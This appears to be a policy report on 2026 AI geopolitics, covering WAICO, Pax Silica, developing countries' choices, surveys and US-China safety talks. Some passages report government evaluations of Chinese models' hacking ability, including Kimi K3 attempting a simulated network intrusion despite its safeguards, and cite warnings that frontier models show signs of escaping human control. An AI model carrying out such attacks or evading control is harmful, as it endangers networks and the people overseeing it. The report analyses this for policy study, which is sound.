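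WAICO's appeal also depends on a steady supply of cheap Chinese AI. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, doubts in the CEIAS collection that the business behind it is secure. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot charge much for it, and fierce competition inside China cuts margins further. Even technical breakthroughs have not impressed investors. If companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba had to stop releasing the weights of their best models to make money, WAICO would have less to offer the countries that joined mainly for access to AI.

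## August to December 2026: Governments told to choose, and how they responded

On 14 August 2026, four weeks after 29 countries founded WAICO in Shanghai, Reuters reported that the US State Department was preparing to tell 35 governments to choose between Chinese and American AI groupings. The American grouping is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI depends on. Until August 2026, a developing country could accept offers from both powers with little harm to its relations with either.

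### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The United States founded Pax Silica with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. Ten of them, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined around the time of a summit in Washington in late June, Tanner and colleagues report.

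At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. They included India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026), and three Gulf states, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

Members of Pax Silica sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a short, non-binding text about supply chains. They say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full AI stack, and they recognize the importance of cooperating to keep sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They do not name China, though their complaints about overcapacity and dumping match common American complaints about Chinese industry. The declaration has no membership fee, voting rule or procedure for leaving, and it doesn't forbid signatories from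 joining other organizations.

The AI Opportunity Statement is mostly about regulation and business. The signatories support "pro-innovation" rules, private investment and wider access to computing power, according to the full text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They also plan to explore exporting "our AI stack" together. This could interest a country like India, which has software companies that want foreign customers, but it offers less to a country that would only be a customer.

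Neither text contains the words "safety", "risk" or "developing countries". Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, told the June summit that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than primarily through restriction, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

### What members get

Helberg called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", but much of the action has yet to happen. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this the government had spent or formally committed. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found that clear,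 practical partnerships between governments and companies were still missing, and urged members to announce some by the first anniversary in December 2026.

The most concrete project is a shipping scheme that starts in Panama. Exporters would attach a secure digital record to a cargo of chips or minerals, software would estimate the risk of a problem with the cargo, and customs officers could clear low-risk cargo faster. The State Department wants to commit up to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), and would extend the scheme to other members if the pilot works. Panama's ports could gain business, but a member that neither makes nor ships such goods would gain very little.

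On 15 November ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven founders and the first three countries to join them, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. According to The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026), they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and proposed five working groups. None of the Latin American members signed, so the countries with the most influence over what counts as "sensitive" are mostly rich.

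Joining can also cause trouble at home, as it did in the Philippines. The country signed in April 2026 and set aside about 4,000 acres in New Clark City, north of Manila, for a factory and AI zone. Farmers' groups opposed the loss of farmland. In May, the head of the agency that manages the land said Washington had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. The Philippine government kept the zone under its own law.

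### The draft letter

Martina (2026), in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, reported for Reuters that the State Department had addressed the draft to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, including some that had not joined Pax Silica. Officials urged these countries to "choose deliberately" and described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. They did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters the message was "you can't have it both ways". Countries that also joined the Chinese framework would lose their place in the American one.

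The draft was undated, and the State Department would not comment. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that the department had still not sent it by mid-August, and no public report seems to have confirmed since then that it did. The draft is therefore evidence of what some American officials wanted, but it may never have become policy. The governments concerned could still read about it in the press.

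The American official argued that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative that promotes a competing one. This argument has some merit where members share secrets. If Pax Silica's working groups discuss weaknesses in a port's computer systems, for example, members will want to know who else hears about them.

The argument is weaker for the two groups as a whole. The Pax Silica Declaration does not require exclusivity, so the letter would have added a condition that members had not agreed to. WAICO has so far promised mainly training and practical cooperation, and taking a course in Shanghai does not give an official access to American chip designs. Excluding a government from Pax Silica would also not stop people in its country from downloading Chinese models. According to The Next Web, users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three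 billion times in six months.

China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicizing trade and technology, and that such actions would "serve no one's interests", according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a later version of the Reuters story. State media were harsher. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), in the *Global Times*, quoted observers who called the demand coercive and a "zero-sum" move that could split the industry's supply chains.

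China did not publicly threaten to expel WAICO members that joined Pax Silica, which allowed it to present itself as the more tolerant partner. But its commerce ministry later promised WAICO members extra help with technology exports, so China also uses access to technology to reward countries that join its organization.

The threat's effect on membership is unclear. WAICO grew from 29 signatories to 38 in its first month, but the Chinese foreign ministry still counted 38 in November. The threat may have discouraged other governments, or those that wanted to join may have already done so by August.

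### Who belongs to which

The table compares WAICO's 37 named signatories at the end of July with the 24 countries in Pax Silica in August. The European Union is Pax Silica's 25th signatory, and some lists also include Paraguay and Portugal. No public source names WAICO's 38th member.

| | Group of 77 members, without China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | None | Kazakhstan |
| **Pax Silica only** | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Panama, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Australia, Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Sweden, United States |
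| **WAICO only** | Algeria, Brazil, Brunei, Cambodia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Dominica, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Venezuela, Vietnam, Zambia | Belarus, China, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Serbia, Uzbekistan |
| **Neither** | 94 members, including Bangladesh, Egypt, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Thailand | Including Canada, Mexico and Türkiye |

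About 70% of the Group of 77 had joined neither group. The two groups have only 60 named members, including China and the United States, fewer than the roughly ninety countries that have picked a camp according to Voronoi's popular map of the rivalry, *The AI Cold War* (2026).

WAICO has 13 African members and Pax Silica has none. This is partly because the groups have different purposes. Washington looked first for countries with chip factories, capital, minerals or shipping routes, while China invited any state to join. But African countries have minerals too, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the world's largest cobalt producer, belongs to neither group.

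### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Martina reports that it was the only country known to have joined both, and that this alarmed Washington.

Kazakhstan had something to offer each side. American officials wanted its critical minerals and promoted it as the first Central Asian member. In November 2025 it had agreed to let an American company develop tungsten deposits and signed a memorandum on buying up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips. China, which shares a long border with Kazakhstan, got a deputy prime minister's signature, and President Tokayev spoke warmly about WAICO's future. In return, Kazakhstan can expect training places and access to the AI centre that Xi promised the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

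Kazakh officials have long described their foreign policy as "multi-vector", meaning that they seek good relations with Russia, China and the West at once. Joining both groups fits that policy. The Kazakh embassy in Washington did not respond when Reuters asked about the letter, and lists of both groups' members still included Kazakhstan in November. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did Germany or Sweden, so its absence is not good evidence of punishment.

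### India

India was not in Pax Silica at its launch, and opposition politicians asked why. It joined on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi, and later signed both the AI Opportunity Statement and the San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the November declaration as a shared effort to protect supply chains amid competition with China.

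Most of the benefits have yet to arrive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Indian media had described Pax Silica as a semiconductor club, while the State Department had always presented it as more about AI. India was already attracting large American investments without Pax Silica. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for cloud services, AI and training across the country.

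India cooperated with Washington on protecting technology. Its political support was probably more important, because India is the largest country in the Global South. India gave China much less. It stayed out of WAICO and has banned many Chinese apps since a deadly border clash in 2020.

India has still used Chinese technology on its own terms. In January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, said India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. India clearly leans towards Washington in diplomacy, but its officials saw risks in depending on American or Chinese suppliers.

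### Malaysia

Malaysia's short-lived announcement about Huawei chips in May 2025 showed how quickly American pressure could affect a smaller country. After Deputy Minister Teo's office withdrew the remarks, the trade ministry called the project a private venture that the government had not developed or endorsed. This let the government distance itself from Huawei without banning the use of Chinese AI.

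Malaysia had a lot to lose. In 2024 Microsoft had promised to invest $2.2 billion in cloud and AI services there, and Google had promised $2 billion. Data centres in the southern state of Johor also depended heavily on Nvidia chips. American officials suspected that some of these chips were being diverted to China.

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or trans-ship advanced American AI chips, which was more useful to Washington than a signed commitment. The ministry said that Malaysia would not tolerate attempts to get around export controls. Anyone sending these chips to a third country, including those inside servers, now had to notify the Malaysian government at least 30 days in advance.

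A year later Malaysia joined WAICO and stayed out of Pax Silica. It helps enforce the American rules that China most dislikes, even though it is formally in China's camp. Of the four kinds of support a government can give, this enforcement is the closest to a shared rule. Malaysia's chip permits have probably helped American policy more than many of the signatures on the AI Opportunity Statement.

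### Brazil

Brazil was one of the largest economies to join WAICO. President Lula had argued at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. Leaders at the summit, including China's premier, called for global AI governance centred on the UN.

Brazil's decision to join a Chinese organization probably had as much to do with its wider foreign relations as with AI. A year earlier, President Trump had announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Joining showed that Brazil had other partners.

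Yet Brazil went on taking investment from both sides. Microsoft promised 14.7 billion reais for cloud and AI infrastructure in 2024. In December 2025 TikTok, the video app founded by China's ByteDance, announced a data centre project in the state of Ceará worth more than 200 billion reais. Brazil offered foreign companies a large market and plentiful renewable electricity. It also planned to spend 23 billion reais on its own AI by 2028. This spending fits Belli's demanding definition of sovereignty better than the rest of Brazil's policy does, because it could give the country the people and machines to examine foreign systems.

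Brazil signed on to WAICO but did not join Pax Silica, so it made no comparable promise to Washington. It also kept its place in Western forums. France involved Brazil, India and Kenya throughout the G7 summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues.

### Kenya

Kenya's choices predate the present rivalry over AI. In 2019 it signed a deal worth about $170 million with Huawei, backed by Chinese finance, for a national data centre and other systems at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion project that included a geothermal-powered data centre, which has since stalled.

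Kenya joined the American-led network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 and WAICO in July 2026. Officials presented the country's March 2025 AI strategy as a national plan built on digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. A Kenyan regulator could, in principle, learn testing methods from the network and also send engineers to a course in Shanghai.

Kenya's most valuable contribution may be data. In December 2025 it signed a five-year health agreement with the United States that provided for up to $1.6 billion in American funding and the sharing of health data. A week later, a Kenyan court suspended the transfer of personal health data after a consumer group challenged the agreement. The deal was about health aid, but companies also need medical records to train medical AI. The case shows that Kenya's courts can block part of an agreement its president wants.

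### Agreements outside the two camps

On 2 September 2026, nearly three weeks after the draft letter became public, China and the United States joined the same statement on emerging technologies. Innovation ministers from the G20, which the United States chaired that year, agreed on it by consensus. It covered pro-innovation policy, workforce development, intellectual property, standards and investment in AI's industrial supply chains, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

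China's participation casts doubt on the Examiner opinion piece's view that the statement is the beginning of an American answer to WAICO. The statement covers many of the same subjects as the AI Opportunity Statement, so Beijing was apparently willing to endorse ideas that Washington had made a sign of partnership with the United States. Safety is not among the subjects the Examiner lists, and its absence may help explain why everyone could agree.

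The G20 cannot replace a forum open to all developing countries. India and Indonesia are members, but most of Africa is represented there only through the African Union. In November 2025 Trump had also said that South Africa would not be invited to the American-hosted summit.

Another body outside the camps, the AI for Good Global Commission, brings together governments and companies. The International Telecommunication Union helped launch it in July 2026 with about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues list leaders from Kazakhstan, Togo, Singapore and Nigeria among them, alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Those four countries cover every combination of membership in WAICO and Pax Silica. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

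### What opinion surveys can show

The best-known survey question about choosing sides comes from the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. Every year it asks Southeast Asian researchers, officials, business people and others who follow regional affairs which power ASEAN should align with if it had to choose. The share choosing China rose from 39% in 2023 to 50.5% in 2024, then fell to 48% in 2025.

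The 2024 survey had 1,994 respondents and weighted each country equally in the regional result. Its national results can be compared with what governments did two years later.

| Country | Chose China in 2024 | Membership in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 75% | WAICO |
| Indonesia | 73% | WAICO |
| Laos | 71% | WAICO |
| Brunei | 70% | WAICO |
| Thailand | 52% | Neither |
| Cambodia | 45% | WAICO |
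| Myanmar | 42% | WAICO |
| Singapore | 39% | Pax Silica |
| Vietnam | 21% | WAICO |
| Philippines | 17% | Pax Silica |

The pattern holds at both extremes except in Vietnam, where almost four in five respondents preferred the United States but the government joined WAICO. Vietnam has a territorial dispute with China, but it also shares a long border and trades heavily with it. Its government may well distrust China and still want to know what happens inside a Chinese organization.

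The question also requires a choice that most respondents reject. When asked in the 2024 survey how ASEAN should respond to the rivalry, only 8% said it had to choose a side. The largest group, 47%, wanted ASEAN to become more resilient and united to resist pressure from both countries.

Afrobarometer, a research network that interviews representative samples of adults face to face, found similar attitudes in 34 African countries between 2019 and 2021. Among respondents, 63% considered China's influence positive and 60% said the same of America's. Asked for the best model for their country's development, 33% named the United States and 22% China. Most people evidently did not think that liking one power meant rejecting the other. But the interviews predate ChatGPT, and favourable views of China may reflect projects such as new roads rather than AI.

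In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, nine of them middle-income, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% across the countries trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The EU's lead is a problem for both powers, but the sample leaned towards Europe and other rich countries and included only three countries from sub-Saharan Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

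A government can use the public's general opinion of China or the United States to judge how much political trouble to expect from an agreement with either country, but not to decide which cloud service a ministry should buy or to predict whether citizens would accept that country's rules for AI. For example, people who admire American universities may still object to Washington being able to switch off their hospital's software.

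### How well "hedging" describes this

Only Kazakhstan joined both groups, so hedging is rare if measured by membership. Most developing countries joined neither. Some may have stayed out to keep their options open, but others may have had small foreign ministries with more urgent work, or may never have been invited to join Pax Silica. Without evidence of a government's reasons, it is safer to describe staying out as abstention rather than hedging.

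Hedging is much more common in technology and investment. Malaysia, Brazil and Kenya joined only WAICO but rely on American companies for important parts of their AI infrastructure. *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations* (El-Taher, 2026) warns that the letter could end years of balancing between suppliers if Washington sent it in its reported form. None of the three countries belongs to Pax Silica, so for now they have more to fear from American chip controls than from expulsion.

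The word "hedging" can suggest more strategy than there was, since companies often choose suppliers on price. Kazakhstan's openly multi-vector policy is the clearest example of deliberate hedging by a government. India comes close by siding with Washington in diplomacy while hosting Chinese models on its own servers and building its own industry.

Hedging also doesn't guarantee independence. A country that runs a Chinese model on American chips may have added a second dependency instead of reducing the first. It is better protected if it can replace one supplier with another, which takes engineers, money and contracts it can exit. Brazil and India can manage much of this, but Togo and Lesotho, which also joined WAICO, would find it far harder.

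## Whether either offer amounts to a more legitimate safety regime

Neither offer yet amounts to a more legitimate safety regime. China's gives developing countries a more formal place, while the American government publishes more about what dangerous models can do. But neither requires the companies that build frontier models to test them, report accidents or withhold dangerous ones, so there are still few rules for anyone to accept or reject.

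China offers developing countries WAICO and the models, training and cooperation centres around it. The United States offers them export packages and Pax Silica. Both governments also have safety institutions at home, which are mostly separate from these offers but show what each could share.

### Chinese tests and promises

The most detailed Chinese safety plan was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. Under its two sets of thresholds, a developer should add safeguards and limit who can use the model at a yellow line, and suspend development or release at a red line.

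The two organizations also tested Chinese and foreign models for these risks, and the laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that China had previously given limited attention to dangers such as AI deceiving its developers or spreading knowledge of biological weapons. The framework is voluntary, so a company does not break the law by crossing a red line.

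China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. Its founders wanted early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which is stronger language than in China's 2023 initiative or 2025 action plan. One of the association's leaders, Zeng Yi, had told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

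AI Frontiers reported, however, that in 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It is a coalition of existing bodies with its hub at Tsinghua University, and it mainly represents China abroad. Some of its members test models, but the association was not set up to do so itself, so a regulator from Nairobi who could attend its panels probably could not ask it to examine a product.

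In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment found these very similar to the promises developers had made at the Seoul summit. The companies promised to attack their own models to find severe dangers, disclose what the models can and cannot do, and organize themselves to keep frontier systems secure. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the commitments in July 2025, which matters in Africa because DeepSeek is more popular there than in most other regions.

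A few Chinese companies also signed the Seoul commitments. None had fulfilled them by 2025, according to AI Frontiers, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. Technical standards may be a better way to change companies' behavior. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in early 2025 that national plans for AI standards referred explicitly to frontier safety.

### A warning in *Qiushi*

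On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which went much further than China's diplomatic texts. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI rapidly improving itself, AI could develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. It added that no country could contain such risks alone.

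*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for a slowdown. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what the essay warns about.

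The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants governments to draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but opposes imposing a single regulatory template on every country. Qing Yuan wouldStart cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Starting where agreement is easy may build trust, but it leaves the gravest danger until last. The essay does not propose inspecting laboratories or limiting what they train.

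### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

CAISI has tested several Chinese models. An early evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found DeepSeek behind in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

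In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing any results. Two of the nine were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

CAISI combined the results using a method from school examinations. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving easier ones.

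After rescaling, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. The models were almost level in mathematics and furthest apart in cyberattack, where DeepSeek's model solved 32% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

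These scores mostly measure ability. A health ministry could learn from them how well the model writes software, but not whether it would leak patient records or help a criminal.

A later test came closer to safety. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 for its ability to break into computers. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

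| Task | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into full control of the target | 0 | 20 on average |
| Progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |
| Complete the whole attack, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the network attack. The simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a real company would be harder to attack. Still, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and its one success in ten attempts means that it can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has initial access.

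The evaluators had switched off some safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. The test therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards are weak, but not how much better the American ones are.

### An interested tester

CAISI is part of the department that promotes American AI exports, so it has a stake in how Chinese models perform. The White House listed CAISI's project on standards for AI agents among its measures to spread American technology abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the Kimi K3 results as proof that the United States still leads.

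Some of CAISI's choices are better suited to marketing than to safety evaluation. When it tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it counted downloads and reported that few people had adopted the model. It compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's costs with those of one American model, the only one that met its criteria for price and ability. Rankings also depend on the tasks tested. Chatham House reports that Kimi K3 was in the top three on the Vals Index.

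But the numbers look reliable. CAISI described its methods, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check for errors, and reported where the Chinese model was cheaper. It tested Kimi K3 with a British partner and found that the strongest American models are much better at hacking, which is not reassuring about American AI. The bias is more likely to lie in which models CAISI examines and how politicians use the results.

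These free reports are probably the most useful American safety help for buyers so far. A regulator in Lima or Cairo could learn from the Kimi K2 test that the model was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in Spanish and Arabic. The export programme adds no right of access to test results or testing tools. The standards for AI agents could help later, if foreign regulators have a say in them.

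### Duties that reach the builders

Both offers have achieved almost nothing for frontier safety so far. The duties that reach developers come from their own governments, which did not need WAICO, Pax Silica or an export package to act. Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and it also runs voluntary checks before release. Beijing regulates its companies' models at home and has drafted controls on exporting them.

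The offers may even add some risk. Both powers are encouraging ministries to adopt AI faster than most regulators can learn to test it. China is also helping to spread models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

WAICO has one potential advantage, because China is a member and several frontier developers are Chinese. If the Council agreed that members must report serious accidents, the Chinese government could apply the rule to Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Neither Pax Silica nor the export programme has a comparable body in which Kenya or Indonesia could propose obligations for Anthropic or OpenAI.

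### Votes, complaints and exits

The table applies the other three questions to both offers, with the UN's scientific panel and dialogue as a benchmark.

| | China's offer | American offer | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can vote or amend?** | WAICO members, under a voting rule that is still unclear | Nobody abroad for the packages; Pax Silica has no voting rule | All member states, through the General Assembly |
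| **What is published?** | Summaries of WAICO's aims and organs, but no public record of its work | Programme rules and CAISI's tests, but no reasons for the June order | The panel's reports, the co-chairs' summary and donations |
| **Who can complain?** | Member governments, with no known route for the public | Buyers, under their contracts; not the foreigners cut off in June | Governments, companies and civil groups can speak, but cannot force a remedy |
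| **What does refusing cost?** | Possibly slower access to restricted technology | Possibly partner status, if officials act on the draft letter | Almost nothing |

China's offer does better than the American one on participation, though less clearly than WAICO's membership list suggests. A Council seat gives a country more say than it would have as a customer, but there is no public record of a smaller member changing WAICO's text or blocking a Chinese proposal. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates take part in Pax Silica working groups on sensitive technology, where they may have more practical influence than Lesotho has in WAICO. Most of the Global South, however, is outside Pax Silica.

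On accountability, the American side is ahead in the information it publishes. CAISI has made its evaluations public, though they mostly cover Chinese models. The Shanghai laboratory deserves credit for testing Chinese models as well as foreign ones. Neither side gives outsiders a way to penalize it. A clinic in Dhaka that lost access to Fable 5 in June had nowhere to appeal, and WAICO has no known procedure for a Tanzanian citizen harmed by a member's AI system.

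Countries have so far been fairly free to accept or decline either offer. Most members of the Group of 77 joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica, and there is little sign that either power punished them for staying out. Washington has pressed harder in public, with its draft letter and its warning about Huawei chips. China has been more tolerant, but nobody has tested how it would treat a member that left WAICO.

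Leaving is also a technical matter, and it is easier for the minority of DeepSeek users who run its models on their own machines.

The UN bodies allow for more participation and consent than either offer, so neither power can claim to be filling a gap. But the UN bodies cannot impose duties on developers, so their results are no better. Qing Yuan calls the UN framework the most authoritative and representative one but says it struggles to coordinate global efforts. Both China and the United States could strengthen it.

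### Washington and Beijing on their own

The two powers also discuss AI directly, without other countries. Trump and Xi talked about guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Their next summit, in Washington in September, also ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). According to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

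Late on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new term.

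A near miss may have helped the New York talks. Wang Zhiyuan (王智远, 2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who that spring used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American aircraft had already taken off to intercept it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN published the story two days before the negotiators met, but neither government has linked the incident to the talks.

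A quick call could prevent a clash in such a case, but it is hard to know when to make one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Wang Zhiyuan adds that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. The American trade representative kept chip controls off the agenda.

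Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) adds that Trump thought regulation could hamper innovation. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports.

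Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi asks both countries to guard against its risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

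For now, the bilateral track consists of an unfinished telephone line and a promise that only one side has described. It could still become the most effective safety arrangement, because the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. If both required accident reports and tests before release, the rules would cover most frontier developers. Two governments can also agree faster than 193, and each has ways to penalize the other for cheating.

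A deal between Washington and Beijing could leave other countries worse off. If an American AI agent damaged Indonesia's power grid, a communication channel between the two powers would not oblige either of them to notify Jakarta. They might also agree to withhold the strongest models from all other countries. That could reduce misuse, but it would also protect their own lead, and outsiders would struggle to tell which aim was the main one.

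Third countries are already affected by decisions they had no part in. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that Bessent expected this to curtail remote access. Countries such as Malaysia, which host data centres full of American chips, could lose business and have to do more enforcement. A bilateral deal would also need those countries' help, because developers can train models outside China and the United States.

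The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how a bargain between two powers can expand to include other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts, but other states won changes, and countries without nuclear weapons gained a promise of peaceful nuclear technology in return for not acquiring weapons. Many of them still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. A Chinese-American agreement on AI would be easier to defend if the two governments published its terms, warned countries affected by an incident, and let others join and propose amendments.

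### The best case for each offer

China's best argument is that it gives developing countries a seat in an organization and a copy of a model, both of which are hard to take back. It can also present itself as the steadier supplier. In the CEIAS collection, Blablová suggests that China might seem more stable and predictable after Washington's rapid policy changes. The Communist Party has great power over Chinese companies, so those companies would probably have to follow any safety rule Beijing accepted in WAICO. These advantages would make WAICO a promising place to build a safety regime, but its members have not started.

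The American case is that the United States can control frontier models where they are developed. Most frontier developers are there, and they can watch how customers use a closed model and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. CAISI can measure what such a model might do. A government with these powers can protect people in Malawi from a dangerous model even though Malawians have no vote in Washington. It can also act within days, as it did in June, which an organization of 38 states would struggle to do.

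The American case rests on results alone, so it depends on Washington using its power for safety. After the June order, a foreign government could not tell whether the order was a safety measure, a mistake or a display of power. The American case is stronger for handling an emergency next month, but it gives other countries little reason to trust the arrangement for ten years.

### Is access part of safety?

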